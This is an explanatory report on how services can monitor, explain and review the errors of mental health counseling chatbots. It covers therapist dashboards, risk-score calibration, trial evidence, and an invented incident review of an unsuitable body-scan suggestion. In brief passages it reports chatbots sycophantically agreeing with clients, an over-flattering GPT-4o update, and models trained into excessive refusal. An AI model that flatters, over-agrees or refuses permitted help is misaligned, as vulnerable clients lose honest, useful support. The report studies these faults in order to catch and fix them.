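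Grow Therapy's clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations for comparison. They confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues, three of whom work for the company, say the flags capture a substantial proportion of the quality problems. The ratio alone can't establish this. If the monitor flagged 500 of 10,000 conversations, and 40 percent of those were poor compared with 10 percent of the rest, there would be 200 poor conversations with flags and 950 without. The flags would help reviewers use their time well, but would miss 83 percent of the poor conversations.

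### Misreadings without a risk word

A crisis monitor would probably not flag the CounselPlex conversation in which the chatbot kept returning to a breakup, because the client wasn't in danger and the replies were polite. None of ASTRA's eight categories covers misreading the client's problem or suggesting an unsuitable exercise. The closest category is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks, for which ASTRA had its lowest sensitivity.

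Grow Therapy's quality scores can help find some of these cases. In one of the company's simulated tests, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder who snaps at people. The chatbot agrees that the friend is behaving badly and suggests keeping a distance, without exploring any other view. The automatic evaluation rated the conversation unacceptable on three of eight qualities, including whether the chatbot avoided simply agreeing with the client.

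Human reviewers found the same behavior in real conversations. They traced it to the chatbot's memory of the conversation, which led it to adopt more and more of the client's view over many turns. The company shortened that memory, and Scult and colleagues report an improvement but give no figures. The reviewers also found that the safety monitor had mistaken clients' descriptions of panic for emergencies, interrupted the conversation and shown crisis resources. The company then adjusted the monitor's threshold.

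A service could also search for signs that the client is correcting the chatbot, such as "that's not what I meant", a repeated explanation, or a conversation that ends right after the chatbot suggests an exercise. In the breakup conversation, the client's next message contradicted the label. This search would also pick up clients who changed their minds or had to leave, so the service would need to check the results against clinicians' judgments and keep reading a random sample of conversations.

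## What should the therapist's dashboard show?

The log entry for a single reply can have more than a dozen fields, and therapists have little time to read them. Zou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, report a psychiatrist's estimate that clinicians often have about five minutes to review a patient's information before a session. A dashboard therefore has to show a little at first and let the therapist open the rest. Four levels of view can do this, each supporting a different decision:

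| View | Therapist's decision | What the therapist sees | What the engineer sees instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseload | Who needs attention first? | Flagged clients, the reason for each flag and how long it has waited | Flag rates and failed checks across all clients, by model version |
| Client over time | Should this client's exercises or use of the chatbot change? | The client's own ratings, exercises tried, corrections by the client | Dates of changes to the model, instructions and memory |
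| Conversation | Where did it start to go wrong? | The full transcript, with flags and state estimates beside the messages | Errors, retries and delays |
| Single reply | What went wrong, and who should fix it? | The client's words, the state estimate, the material in the prompt and the action taken | The full prompt, sampling settings and record fingerprints |

The therapist and the engineer need the same session and turn numbers so that they can discuss the same reply. The therapist doesn't need to see the random seed, and the engineer usually doesn't need the client's name. The dashboard should also show a plain notice if the chatbot's configuration has changed since the client's last session, because that may explain why the chatbot is behaving differently.

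The closest design studies tested dashboards for therapy homework, sensor data and simulated therapy. None tested whether a therapist could reconstruct a chatbot's error. Their results can guide the design of a review dashboard, but they don't show that one would work.

### The caseload and the client over time

The number of flagged clients may be manageable. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot of a clinician-supervised chatbot, 8 percent of participants triggered at least one safety alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call. At that rate, about four clients in a caseload of 50 would be flagged over a similar period. The pilot excluded people at higher risk, so an ordinary caseload could produce more.

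The dashboard should show how long each flag has been waiting as well as the client's risk score. If it sorts clients only by risk score, a moderate flag that nobody has opened for two days may stay at the bottom. Clients without flags also need a status, such as "No flags, 14 of 14 conversations checked", because an empty row could mean that the safety monitor found nothing or that it never ran. Someone has to be responsible for reading the list. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, only a few chatbots had people monitoring them during use.

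To track one client over time, *Mentalic Net* (2025) proposes charting the sentiment of the client's conversations (how positive or negative the language is) and alerting professionals when the client seems to get worse. Its developers demonstrated this only on synthetic data. Sentiment is also a doubtful measure of progress. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) point out that painful memories and passing hopelessness can be a necessary part of therapy. They therefore let people interpret a rise in hopelessness instead of automatically counting it as harm.

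The dashboard should show the client's own mood ratings separately from the chatbot's estimates of the client's state. If it merges them into one line, a repeated misreading will look like a trend in the client's condition. Ratings from before and after each exercise would be especially useful because they could show patterns that no single conversation would establish, such as one client's distress rising whenever the chatbot suggests slow breathing.

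### The conversation view and the red-teaming dashboard

Steenstra and colleagues' dashboard, published in February 2026, is the closest existing model for a conversation view. They built it for red teaming (deliberately probing a system for failures). Simulated patients with alcohol use disorder had 369 sessions with four chatbots, a deliberately harmful chatbot or a self-help booklet. The dashboard opens with charts comparing the chatbots and the booklet, which users can filter by patient type or session. Selecting a crisis opens the relevant part of the transcript with the critical lines highlighted.

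Another chart shows the patient's state at each turn, with qualities such as hopelessness rated from 1 to 5. Selecting a point shows why a rating changed. For example, hopelessness might rise from 4 to 5 because the patient believes the therapist ignored their struggle.

A dashboard for real clients can't offer this last feature. The program that plays a simulated patient records the patient's state, but nobody has such a record for a real client. The dashboard has only the chatbot's estimate, which may be wrong. It should label the estimate as the chatbot's and place it next to what the client wrote afterwards. In the "breakup" conversation, the therapist would see the chatbot's estimate beside the client's explanation that the thoughts were chronic and hard to control.

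Nine people tried the red-teaming dashboard: three mental health professionals, two AI engineers, two red teamers and two policy experts. They had five minutes for each task, such as judging whether a chatbot was safe enough for a referral. They gave the dashboard an average usability score of 77 out of 100, while the usual average for websites is 68. They rated its usefulness and trustworthiness at 4.0 out of 5.

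The engineers valued it for locating where and why a chatbot failed. The mental health professionals saw uses for it in matching clients to chatbots and in training for rare crises. One professional was struck that a chatbot had high ratings from simulated patients but many adverse outcomes, and remembered being a well-liked therapist with poor results early in their career. A dashboard that shows client satisfaction should therefore show other outcomes beside it.

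Participants most often requested a comparison with human counselors. Without one, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had caused a high rate of adverse outcomes or whether that rate was normal for these patients. Several also trusted the data more after the researchers explained how they had validated the simulated patients. That is a reason to state on the dashboard how the service checked its labels, although greater trust doesn't show that people made better decisions. The study included only three mental health professionals, so it gives a limited picture of what therapists need.

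### The single reply

In this view, the therapist needs the client's exact message and the chatbot's exact reply, followed by the state estimate, the material available to the model and the action taken.

The dashboard should show the state estimate with its turn number, and the action with the times when someone received and opened any alert. It should label stored facts and exercises "in the prompt" rather than "used", because they may not have influenced the reply.

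The therapist should be able to respond to a misinterpretation from the dashboard. *AIDCare*, a proof of concept for diabetes care, lets clinicians review and correct a language model's replies. In counseling, the client may already have followed the chatbot's advice, so correcting the record isn't enough. The dashboard should therefore offer separate actions for correcting the chatbot's estimate of the client's state, reporting a fault to the engineer and contacting the client.

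### Summaries with source links

Therapists can't read every conversation in full, so they will often start with a summary. Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, developed TheraTrack, a dashboard for the homework that clients do between sessions. They first surveyed 27 licensed therapists. All tracked homework through what clients told them in sessions, and only five also used a digital tool. When asked what they wanted from such a tool, ten chose changes in the client's condition over time, ten chose the client's own insights, and only five chose completion rates.

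TheraTrack combines journals, mood ratings, questionnaires and data such as sleep. The language model GPT-4o writes a summary in which each claim links to the original entry. Therapists can also ask questions, and they see the relevant entries before the model's explanation.

Fourteen therapists explored TheraTrack for 15 to 20 minutes with one simulated client. Eleven strongly agreed that the summaries reduced their workload, and eight reported strong trust in them. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the therapists caught errors.

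The therapists' use of the summaries seemed to depend on experience. The nine therapists with more than three years of practice mainly valued getting to the important information faster. The five newer ones used the summaries to check their own interpretations and gain confidence. Some participants worried that beginners would accept a tidy summary too easily. One way to reduce this risk is to have new therapists write down their own reading of a conversation before they open the summary.

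The source links encouraged some therapists to check the summary but reassured others. One said they trusted the summary because the original data supported it. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary with links can still leave out context or give too much weight to a striking detail.

Links from a summary to the original messages can help a therapist detect false claims, but not omissions. Suppose a summary of the conversation about the silent group reads, "The client felt excluded by two group members and received self-care advice." Both claims are reasonable and link to real messages. A therapist could check each link and still not learn that the client also wrote, "I can't do this anymore."

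The dashboard can reduce this risk by working in the other direction as well. It could mark every client message that no part of the summary refers to, so that the therapist can skim what was left out. Some passages should always appear word for word:

- messages that the classifier scored near its threshold
- messages in which the client corrects the chatbot
- the last thing the client wrote before leaving

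The dashboard should also save the summary the therapist read. TheraTrack's model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so the same entries could produce a different summary the next day. If a therapist missed a warning, a later reviewer needs to know whether the summary included it.

### A narrative or plain facts

Zou and colleagues tested whether clinicians prefer an interpreted account of a patient or the facts alone. Their dashboard, MIND, draws on clinical notes, session transcripts, questionnaires, and data from phones and wearable devices. It presents short statements, each linked to the charts and text that support it, in chronological sections. The comparison version, FACT, presents the same data in four tabs.

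Sixteen licensed clinicians used each version for six minutes to review a simulated patient with depression, then described the patient's condition aloud. They rated both versions from 1 to 7:

| Quality | MIND | FACT | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals hidden insights | 5.75 | 3.93 | Yes |
| Supports decisions | 5.68 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Saves time | 6.25 | 4.69 | Yes |
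| Clinical relevance | 6.13 | 6.13 | No |
| Trustworthiness | 5.93 | 5.87 | No |

All 16 preferred MIND, though their measured workload was about the same with both. The clinicians felt better informed, but the study doesn't show whether they understood the patients better, because the researchers didn't grade the spoken descriptions. The participants also began with a favorable view of AI, averaging 8.1 on a 10-point scale.

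Clinicians gave MIND and the plain facts equal trust ratings, which is a little worrying because MIND adds interpretations that can be wrong even when the underlying facts are right. Most participants checked the original data, but Zou and colleagues noticed two who seemed to trust the AI too much, including one who said they trusted it fully.

MIND's program also had to produce a statement for each planned question, even when it found no statistically significant change. Another part of the program had to propose at least 15 insights per patient, and the dashboard kept four to six of them. These rules ensure that the dashboard always has something to show, but they can make ordinary variation look like a finding. A dashboard for reviewing chatbots should be able to report no unusual findings.

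A narrative is also less useful for finding a misreading if a program builds it from the chatbot's state estimates, because it will repeat their mistakes. For the "breakup" conversation, it might coherently describe a client who can't get over a relationship. Narratives seem best for preparing for a session, while a review of one conversation or reply should start with the plain facts.

### Wording an explanation

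Each of MIND's statements gives a fact and what it might suggest about the patient, such as an earlier bedtime and a possible shift in sleeping patterns. Two clinicians who checked the wording asked for descriptions that stayed close to the data and avoided diagnostic claims. One objected to a sentence linking poor sleep to "digital rumination", and the researchers changed the program to favor descriptions of bedtimes and awakenings.

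MIND prints the second part, the interpretation, in bold. A dashboard for reviewing a misreading should emphasize the fact instead, because the therapist needs to question the interpretation. MIND also doesn't show how uncertain its interpretations are, which Zou and colleagues list as future work. An explanation for a therapist therefore needs to include what the system observed, what it inferred, how certain the inference was and what the system did not consider.

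Here is an invented log line for the reply to the client whose group fell silent:

`14:02:15 turn=18 ctx=20msg risk=0.41 thr=0.50 flag=0 state=low_motivation@16 mem=s3:lost_job ret=activity:0.82,grounding:0.79 filter=R7:replace`

With the linked messages and the list of data sources, the dashboard could present it like this:

| Part | Explanation for the therapist |
|---|---|
| Observed | The client wrote, "Two people from my group stopped talking when I came in. I can't do this anymore." The chatbot drafted a question about what the client meant. A filter replaced it with a standard self-care message, which the client read. |
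| Inferred | The system labeled the client's state "low motivation". It chose this label two turns earlier and did not change it after this message. |
| How sure it was | The risk score was 0.41, below the alert level of 0.50, so this check sent no alert. The system recorded no confidence for the label "low motivation". |
| Not considered | The chatbot had no access to messages before the last 20 or to the crisis plan in the clinic's files. |
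| Not yet known | A stored note about a lost job was in the prompt. Nobody has tested whether it affected the draft. |

The last row keeps an untested possibility separate from the facts. Without that row, a therapist who saw the note about the lost job might assume that it had caused the fault. The filter produced the message that the client read, so the note could only have affected the draft.

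Fixed templates can produce most of this text directly from the log. MIND's program used templates for the first version of its facts so that a language model couldn't alter them, but a model then rephrased the result. A dashboard used for review should keep the template's wording, even if it sounds a little stiff.

### Confidence scores that mislead

A therapist could easily take a risk score of 0.41 to mean a 41 percent chance that the client is in danger. It means this only if the developer has calibrated the classifier, which involves comparing its scores with confirmed cases. Suppose clinicians read a random sample of 200 earlier messages with scores between 0.40 and 0.45 and confirm a risk in six:

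6 / 200 = 0.03, or 3 percent

Because there were only six cases, the true rate could be from about 1 to 6 percent. The dashboard could then show, "Clinicians confirmed a risk in about 3 of 100 messages with similar scores." The sample has to include unflagged messages, since all of these scores are below the threshold. The developer also has to repeat the check when the classifier changes.

Even a calibrated rate describes a group of messages rather than this client. A therapist who knows that the client has attempted suicide before should give "I can't do this anymore" more weight than the 3 percent rate alone would justify.

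The 0.82 for activity planning is just as easy to misinterpret. It measures how closely the exercise matched the search, not the chance that the exercise would help. If the dashboard shows 0.41 and 0.82 side by side in the same format, the therapist may conclude that the system was twice as sure of the exercise as of the danger. The two numbers come from different programs and can't be compared. It would be safer to label the exercise "first of two search results" and show the number only to the engineer.

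### Therapists with disabilities

The design studies don't mention therapists with disabilities among their participants, and some of the dashboards' features could exclude them. TheraTrack uses color to show how severe questionnaire results are, so a therapist who can't distinguish the colors needs the word "severe" or the score itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future versions should explore other visual encodings.

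Screen readers, which turn text on a screen into speech or braille, can't interpret a chart that exists only as an image. Each chart needs a sentence with its main result and a table of its values. Source links should name their destination, such as "client's message, 14:02", because someone who hears ten links out of context can't tell them apart if they all read "source". Highlighted words in a transcript also need a text label.

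Two clinicians in the MIND study complained about too much clicking. This could make the dashboard unusable for a therapist with limited hand movement, so every function, including opening a point on a chart, should also work from the keyboard. If the chatbot speaks with clients, deaf therapists need a transcript that records long pauses and interruptions as well as words. Therapists who read slowly or have trouble concentrating need adjustable text, a stable layout and enough time before the system logs them out.

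Before buying a dashboard, a service could test it by asking a therapist who uses a screen reader to find the client's most worrying sentence and the time someone opened the alert.

### Does seeing more data improve care?

Two randomized trials tested dashboards that showed therapists their patients' digital activity, such as messages and social media use. Therapists liked the dashboards, but their patients may not benefit. Neither trial involved a counseling chatbot.

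In *Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity in the Clinical Care* (2025), Miller, Lhaksampa and colleagues at Johns Hopkins expected a dashboard to help clinicians notice problems earlier. They also expected it to lead to more open conversations, which would strengthen the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between clinician and patient. They randomly assigned 97 patients aged 12 or older with mood or anxiety disorders to usual care with or without the dashboard, and followed them for three months. The dashboard showed when and where patients sent messages, the main themes, and excerpts that stayed hidden until the patient agreed to open them.

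| Outcome | Dashboard | Usual care | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average depression score (0 to 27, higher is worse) | 8.67 | 9.56 | No |
| Visits at which digital activity came up, per patient | 1.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Patient's rating of the therapeutic alliance | 51.16 | 52.18 | No |

Anxiety and general mental health didn't differ significantly either. Clinicians discussed digital activity more often but did not adjust treatment more often. Even with the dashboard, the topic came up at only about one visit in eight.

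The trial doesn't rule out a benefit. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the depression score was 0.83 points lower with the dashboard (95 percent confidence interval, 3.19 points lower to 1.53 points higher). Miller and colleagues couldn't tell how often clinicians opened the dashboard, and they shortened the follow-up from a year because of the pandemic.

An earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania had a similar result. *Effect of Integrating Patient-Generated Digital Data Into Mental Health Therapy* (2022) reports on 115 adults in therapy who received either usual care or regular summaries of their digital data, which their therapists also received. Over two months, the summaries had no significant effect on quality of life, symptoms or the therapeutic alliance.

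Southwick, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Patient-Generated Digital Data Into Mental Health Therapy*, surveyed 56 patients and 44 therapists who had received the summaries in the Pennsylvania trial. Twenty-three patients and 25 therapists described the experience as positive, and 21 patients and 19 therapists described it as neutral. One patient called it negative, and the remaining patients preferred not to answer.

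Participants were less enthusiastic about recommending the dashboard. The researchers used a net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who give a rating of 9 or 10 minus the percentage who give 0 to 6. Patients' score was −22 for recommending it to a friend in therapy. Therapists' score was 14 for recommending it to a colleague and 0 for recommending it to a patient.

Some patients said nothing new came up because of the data. But one therapist reported that several times the data revealed a safety concern and led to a safety assessment. These cases may matter a great deal to a few clients without changing the average, although a single therapist's report can't show how common they are.

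Clients may also change what they share when they know a therapist can see it. One patient in the survey used a private browser for more personal searches. But a participant in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, wanted a care provider to recommend the chatbot and be able to review the conversations.

These trials tested general information about patients' lives, whereas a review dashboard would show a specific fault that somebody can repair. The dashboard may therefore be more useful, but nobody has shown this yet. A direct test would give therapists conversations with known faults, some with the dashboard and some with only the transcript. Researchers could measure how often the therapists identified the right cause, how long they took and how often they blamed the wrong component.

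## How is a review carried out after a misreading?

Once someone notices a misreading, the first task is to check on the client, before turning to technical questions. Three parties share the work. The therapist knows the client and talks to them about what happened. The clinical safety lead is the clinician the service has made responsible for the safety of its digital tools. The vendor is the company that supplies the chatbot, and usually only its staff can run the tests.

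| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attend to the client's safety | Therapist, or the duty clinician if the therapist is away | Contact with the client, urgent limits on the chatbot |
| 2. Preserve the records | Vendor, at the safety lead's request | Dated copies that nobody edits |
| 3. Build a timeline | Safety lead | Events in order, with gaps marked |
| 4. State what a competent therapist would have understood and done | Therapists who don't know the outcome | A written standard for judging the reply |
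| 5. Locate the fault | Vendor runs tests, safety lead chooses them | The step that failed, and how sure the reviewers are |
| 6. Look for contributing conditions | Safety lead, with therapist and vendor | Decisions and working conditions behind the fault |
| 7. Search for similar cases | Vendor searches, clinicians read | An estimate of how often the fault occurs |
| 8. Correct | Vendor changes the software, clinic changes its own procedures | A list of changes with owners and dates |
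| 9. Verify the correction | Vendor tests, safety lead accepts or rejects | Results for the old fault and for new ones |
| 10. Tell the client | Therapist | An explanation, and the client's response to it |

The therapist should admit at the first contact that something went wrong, rather than wait until step 10. In that last step, the therapist adds what the review found.

### Methods from hospitals and AI research

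Hospitals have long used root cause analysis, in which a team works backward from the harm to its underlying causes. In one popular version, the team asks "why?" five times. This gets reviewers past the first answer but can limit them to a single line of causes. Card (2016) objects in *The problem with '5 whys'* that the technique became popular without evidence that it works. Haylor, Sparkes and colleagues (2025), in *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, reviewed 16 articles on investigations after suicides in community mental health care. Several criticize root cause analysis for concentrating on the patient's last contact with clinicians and for producing weak recommendations, though others found it useful. Someone reviewing a chatbot could easily make the same mistake by concentrating on its last reply before the harm.

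England's health service has moved away from root cause analysis. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) tells staff to look for several interacting factors, including people, tasks, technology, surroundings and the wider organization. It cites *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that the method has not worked as well as hoped.

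The framework also lets services match the response to what they can learn. For one unsuitable exercise, an after action review may be enough, in which the people involved discuss what they expected, what happened, how the two differed and what they can learn. A death that probably resulted from problems in care requires a full investigation. According to Clinical Services Journal's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift*, staff have often chosen after action reviews for incidents that would once have triggered an investigation, but many haven't had the chance to learn the skills the new methods require.

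NHS England expects most responses to take one to three months. A chatbot keeps talking to other clients during that time, so any temporary restriction has to come at the start.

Two other approaches deal with AI directly. In the medical algorithmic audit, which Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) proposed, reviewers also check whether an error belongs to a group of similar errors. Recent proposals for AI incidents add ways to sort technical causes and to decide which records to save first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, and a service has to adapt all these methods to counseling. The following case, invented along with its numbers, shows one way to do that.

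### An invented case: a body scan for a client who felt unreal

A client in therapy for the effects of childhood abuse uses the clinic's chatbot between appointments. One evening the client writes that breathing "makes it worse" and that they feel unreal. Feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings is a form of dissociation. The chatbot suggests a body scan with closed eyes, an exercise in which a person slowly moves their attention through the body. Two days later, the client tells the therapist that the exercise left them numb and frightened for about an hour.

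The therapist asks whether the feeling has passed, whether it has come back, and whether the client has had thoughts of self-harm. The two agree to switch off the chatbot's exercises for now and to practice an eyes-open grounding exercise together.

On the dashboard, the therapist then notices an old memory item, "likes breathing exercises". Deleting it could destroy evidence, so the safety lead first asks the vendor to copy the memory, the exercise library and the logs, and to suspend automatic deletion for this conversation.

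Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The full prompt is usually lost with the request unless someone logged it. An exercise library lasts longer but changes as staff edit it, and the model is more stable still. They also point out that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest to get for the party the incident first affects. Their workflow is untested on real investigations, and they call it a first scaffold.

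A service may have less time to review a misreading than it expects. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that, as of 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements under which the provider stored nothing. A client who sees a therapist once a month might report a misreading after the model provider has erased its copy of the conversation.

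### The timeline

The safety lead combines the vendor's log, the clinic's file and the client's account:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Client writes, "The breathing was nice today." Chatbot stores "likes breathing exercises". | Memory log |
| May 19 | Client tells the therapist that closing their eyes brings back memories. | Clinic's file, which the chatbot can't open |
| June 10, 21:02:10 | Client writes, "Tried the breathing, it makes it worse. I feel unreal." | Transcript |
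| 21:02:11 | Risk score is 0.12, below the threshold of 0.50. No flag. | Classifier log |
| 21:02:11 | System records the state estimate "mild anxiety". | State log |
| 21:02:12 | Memory item enters the prompt. Search ranks the body scan first and eyes-open grounding second. | Prompt and search logs |
| 21:02:16 | Chatbot suggests the body scan. Output filter changes nothing. | Transcript, filter log |
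| 21:02 to 21:11 | Client tries the exercise, loses feeling in their hands and stops. | Client's account |
| 21:11 | Client closes the app without writing again. | App log |
| June 11, 08:40 | Duty clinician opens the daily summary: "Relaxation exercise for mild anxiety." | Dashboard log |
| June 12, 15:00 | Client tells the therapist what happened. | Therapist's note |

NHS England recommends treating a timeline as a working document, partly because it shows where information is missing. Here the log had a gap of almost nine minutes, and only the client could say what happened during that time.

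### What a competent therapist would have done

Reviewers already know how the evening ended when they read this timeline, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was at the time. It can make "I feel unreal" look like an unmistakable warning and lead reviewers to hold the May 19 note against the chatbot, even though the chatbot couldn't open it.

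To limit the bias, the safety lead gives three therapists the conversation up to 21:02:10 and the memory item, mixed in with several harmless conversations. The therapists aren't told the client's history or the outcome. Each writes down what the client probably meant, what they would have done and how sure they are. Two suspect dissociation and one suspects panic. All three would have asked what "unreal" felt like, and none would have offered an eyes-closed exercise focused on the body.

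The standard therefore depends only on information that the chatbot had. A competent therapist would have noticed that an inward-looking exercise had just made things worse, asked about it, and chosen something that kept the client's attention on the room. If the three had disagreed, the reviewers would have had to record that the reply was within the range of reasonable practice. Such disagreement could easily occur, since the practitioners who rated conversations for Huang and colleagues had poor agreement on the use of techniques.

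Research supports caution with such exercises, but not a ban. In one of the two studies reported in *Childhood trauma and subclinical PTSD symptoms predict adverse effects and worse outcomes*, childhood trauma and mild post-traumatic symptoms predicted lasting bad effects from mindfulness programs for depression. Many effects of this kind resemble dissociation. *Trauma-related dissociation and altered states of consciousness* (2015) describes body scans as a way to reduce detachment from the body, but warns that clinicians must adapt them for traumatized people, who may otherwise feel overwhelmed.

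Individual reactions vary widely. In *An exploratory mixed methods study of the acceptability and effectiveness*, on a mindfulness course in primary care, one survivor of childhood sexual abuse said the body scan brought "horrible feelings" but kept using a three-minute breathing exercise, while another survivor had no trouble with the body scan. A chatbot therefore can't infer from a trauma history alone which exercise will suit a client, and it should give more weight to the client's own report that breathing makes things worse than to that history.

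The evidence for the alternative is modest. *No Time Like the Present* (2018) found that people had fewer dissociative symptoms while focusing on the present, which fits with using grounding for feelings of unreality. But it also notes that dissociation may itself make it harder to focus on the present.

### Competing explanations

The vendor's engineer suspects the memory item, because an outdated preference for breathing exercises would explain the reply. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes how AI programs that investigate software failures tend to stop at the first explanation that fits. Its remedy is to have several programs investigate separately with different methods. One method compares cases where a fault occurred with similar cases where it could have but did not.

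The safety lead looks for a similar occasion and finds one on May 2, when the same client wrote, "My heart is racing." The system had the same memory item, chose the same label and suggested the same body scan, which the client rated as helpful, so the memory item can't explain the difference. On June 10, the client described feeling unreal, and the system recorded that as mild anxiety too.

The reviewers then list what they would expect to find if each explanation were true. For the counterfactual tests, they count a reply as faulty if it suggests any breathing or body-focused exercise.

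| Explanation | Expected if true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The risk classifier malfunctioned | The message meets its criteria for danger | It looks only for self-harm and violence, and the client mentioned neither |
| A recent update changed the replies | The vendor's change log shows an update before June 10 | No change since April 2, a month before the exercise that helped |
| The memory item caused the suggestion | The fault becomes much rarer without it | 18 of 20 replies faulty with it, 16 of 20 without it |
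| The system lacked a suitable label, so the search returned the wrong exercise | No label covers dissociation, and a different exercise changes the reply | None of the nine labels fits. With grounding in place of the body scan, 3 of 20 replies were faulty |

Removing the memory item lowered the fault rate by 0.10 (95 percent interval −0.13 to 0.33), so the item may have contributed a little or not at all. Replacing the exercise lowered the rate by 0.75 (interval 0.46 to 0.87). When the vendor repeated the original search with "feels unreal" in place of "mild anxiety", grounding came first in the results.

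Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend grading the confidence of each claim in a report. The finding could then read:

- Certain, from the records: the system had no label for dissociation and chose "mild anxiety", and the search for that label ranked the body scan first.
- Well supported, from the tests: having the body scan in the prompt made the faulty suggestion much more likely.
- Undetermined: the effect of the memory item.
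- Unknown: why the language model went along with the body scan when its prompt also contained the words "it makes it worse".

### Contributing conditions and the last person who looked

Every component in this case worked as its developers had specified, so a reviewer who looked only for malfunctions would find nothing to repair. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, points out that many accidents happen without any malfunction.

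Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI incidents into three groups, which may need different repairs. System factors, such as the missing label, come from development. Contextual factors, such as an outdated memory item or a clinical note that the chatbot can't open, come from the particular situation. Cognitive errors are visible failures to take in or use information, such as passing over "it makes it worse". The term describes the system's output and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

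The reviewers also need to know who made the decisions behind these factors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends following aviation, where investigators almost always study the organizational decisions behind a technical failure. In this case, the vendor took its nine labels from questionnaires on anxiety and depression and tested the chatbot only with clients who had those conditions. The clinic then offered it to trauma clients without asking whether the vendor had tested it with them. The vendor and the clinic had both set up monitoring for crises but not for exercises that made a client feel worse.

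The duty clinician was the last person who could have noticed the misreading, but the summary they opened had left out the client's words. The safety lead can test the summary by showing it to other clinicians. If none of them would have called the client, the summary is at fault rather than the clinician. The safety lead should also find out how clinicians use the summaries in practice. The clinic's policy relies on someone reading each one attentively, but this clinician had 70 to get through before the first appointment. More care could have brought help sooner, but it could not have prevented the body scan, because the clinician opened the summary the next morning.

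NHS England's framework excludes blame from these reviews and sends questions about an employee's conduct to a separate process. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a clinical guide, states that clinicians are still accountable for decisions about care. If the summary had quoted "I feel unreal" and the clinician had ignored it, the clinic would have reason to look into that, but the missing label would still need fixing.

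Blaming individuals also tends to produce weak fixes. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) describes research in which root cause analyses most often led to training and reminders of policy. A memo asking clinicians to read summaries more carefully would be an example.

### Similar cases

Liu and colleagues distinguish an error, which may happen only once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to fail under certain conditions. In an audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays, several of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditors then labeled all the cases in the data with such abnormalities and found that the software was wrong in 50 percent of them, compared with 2.5 percent overall.

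The vendor can do the same with "feels unreal". It searches three months of conversations for phrases such as "not in my body" and "watching myself", and clinicians read the 118 results. In 31 of them, the client may have been dissociating, and in 19 of those (61 percent) the chatbot suggested an unsuitable exercise. The clinicians also read 200 random conversations labeled "mild anxiety" and find an unsuitable exercise in eight (4 percent). This looks like a failure mode, though the search finds only clients who used the expected words.

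The 19 clients may need help too, so the safety lead informs their therapists before the review continues. Liu and colleagues also advise reporting errors that caused no harm, because other sites may lack whatever prevented the harm. The vendor should therefore tell the other clinics that use the chatbot about the error.

### Corrections that cause new errors

A correction aimed at one failure can make ordinary conversations worse. Suppose a service responds to a missed crisis by adding a filter that answers every sad message with a helpline notice. If 2,000 messages are sad and 20 of them come from clients in danger, 99 percent of the notices go to clients who are not in danger. A client who writes about missing a dead parent, for example, would get a helpline number. Some clients may stop mentioning sad things, which would leave the safety monitor with less to detect. The service's figures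 would still show that every crisis message got a response.

Haylor and colleagues raise a similar concern about mental health care, where investigations may make the culture overly cautious and treatment more restrictive. AI developers have also overcorrected. Ezell and colleagues note that rewarding models for refusing harmful requests can make them refuse too much.

In the body scan case, the vendor first proposes treating "unreal" and "makes it worse" as signs of a crisis. The safety lead asks for a test on three sets of 40 conversations, where two of the sets contain nothing that needs fixing. A second proposal adds a label for possible dissociation and has the chatbot ask what the client is feeling before it suggests anything.

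| Test conversations | Error counted | Before | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible dissociation | Unsuitable exercise | 29 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Panic, in clients whom breathing has helped | Helpful exercise withheld | 2 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| No distress, such as "the concert was unreal" | Needless crisis notice | 0 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The first proposal prevents the original fault slightly better, but the safety lead chooses the second because it causes far fewer new errors. With 3 faults in 40 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 20 percent, so the clinicians will keep reading samples after the release.

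The vendor makes three other changes. It adds a warning to the body scan's library entry, dates stored preferences so that a client's latest words take priority, and quotes the client's last message in the daily summary. It must then test all the changes together. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI said that changes that had each looked beneficial may have contributed to the problem when combined.

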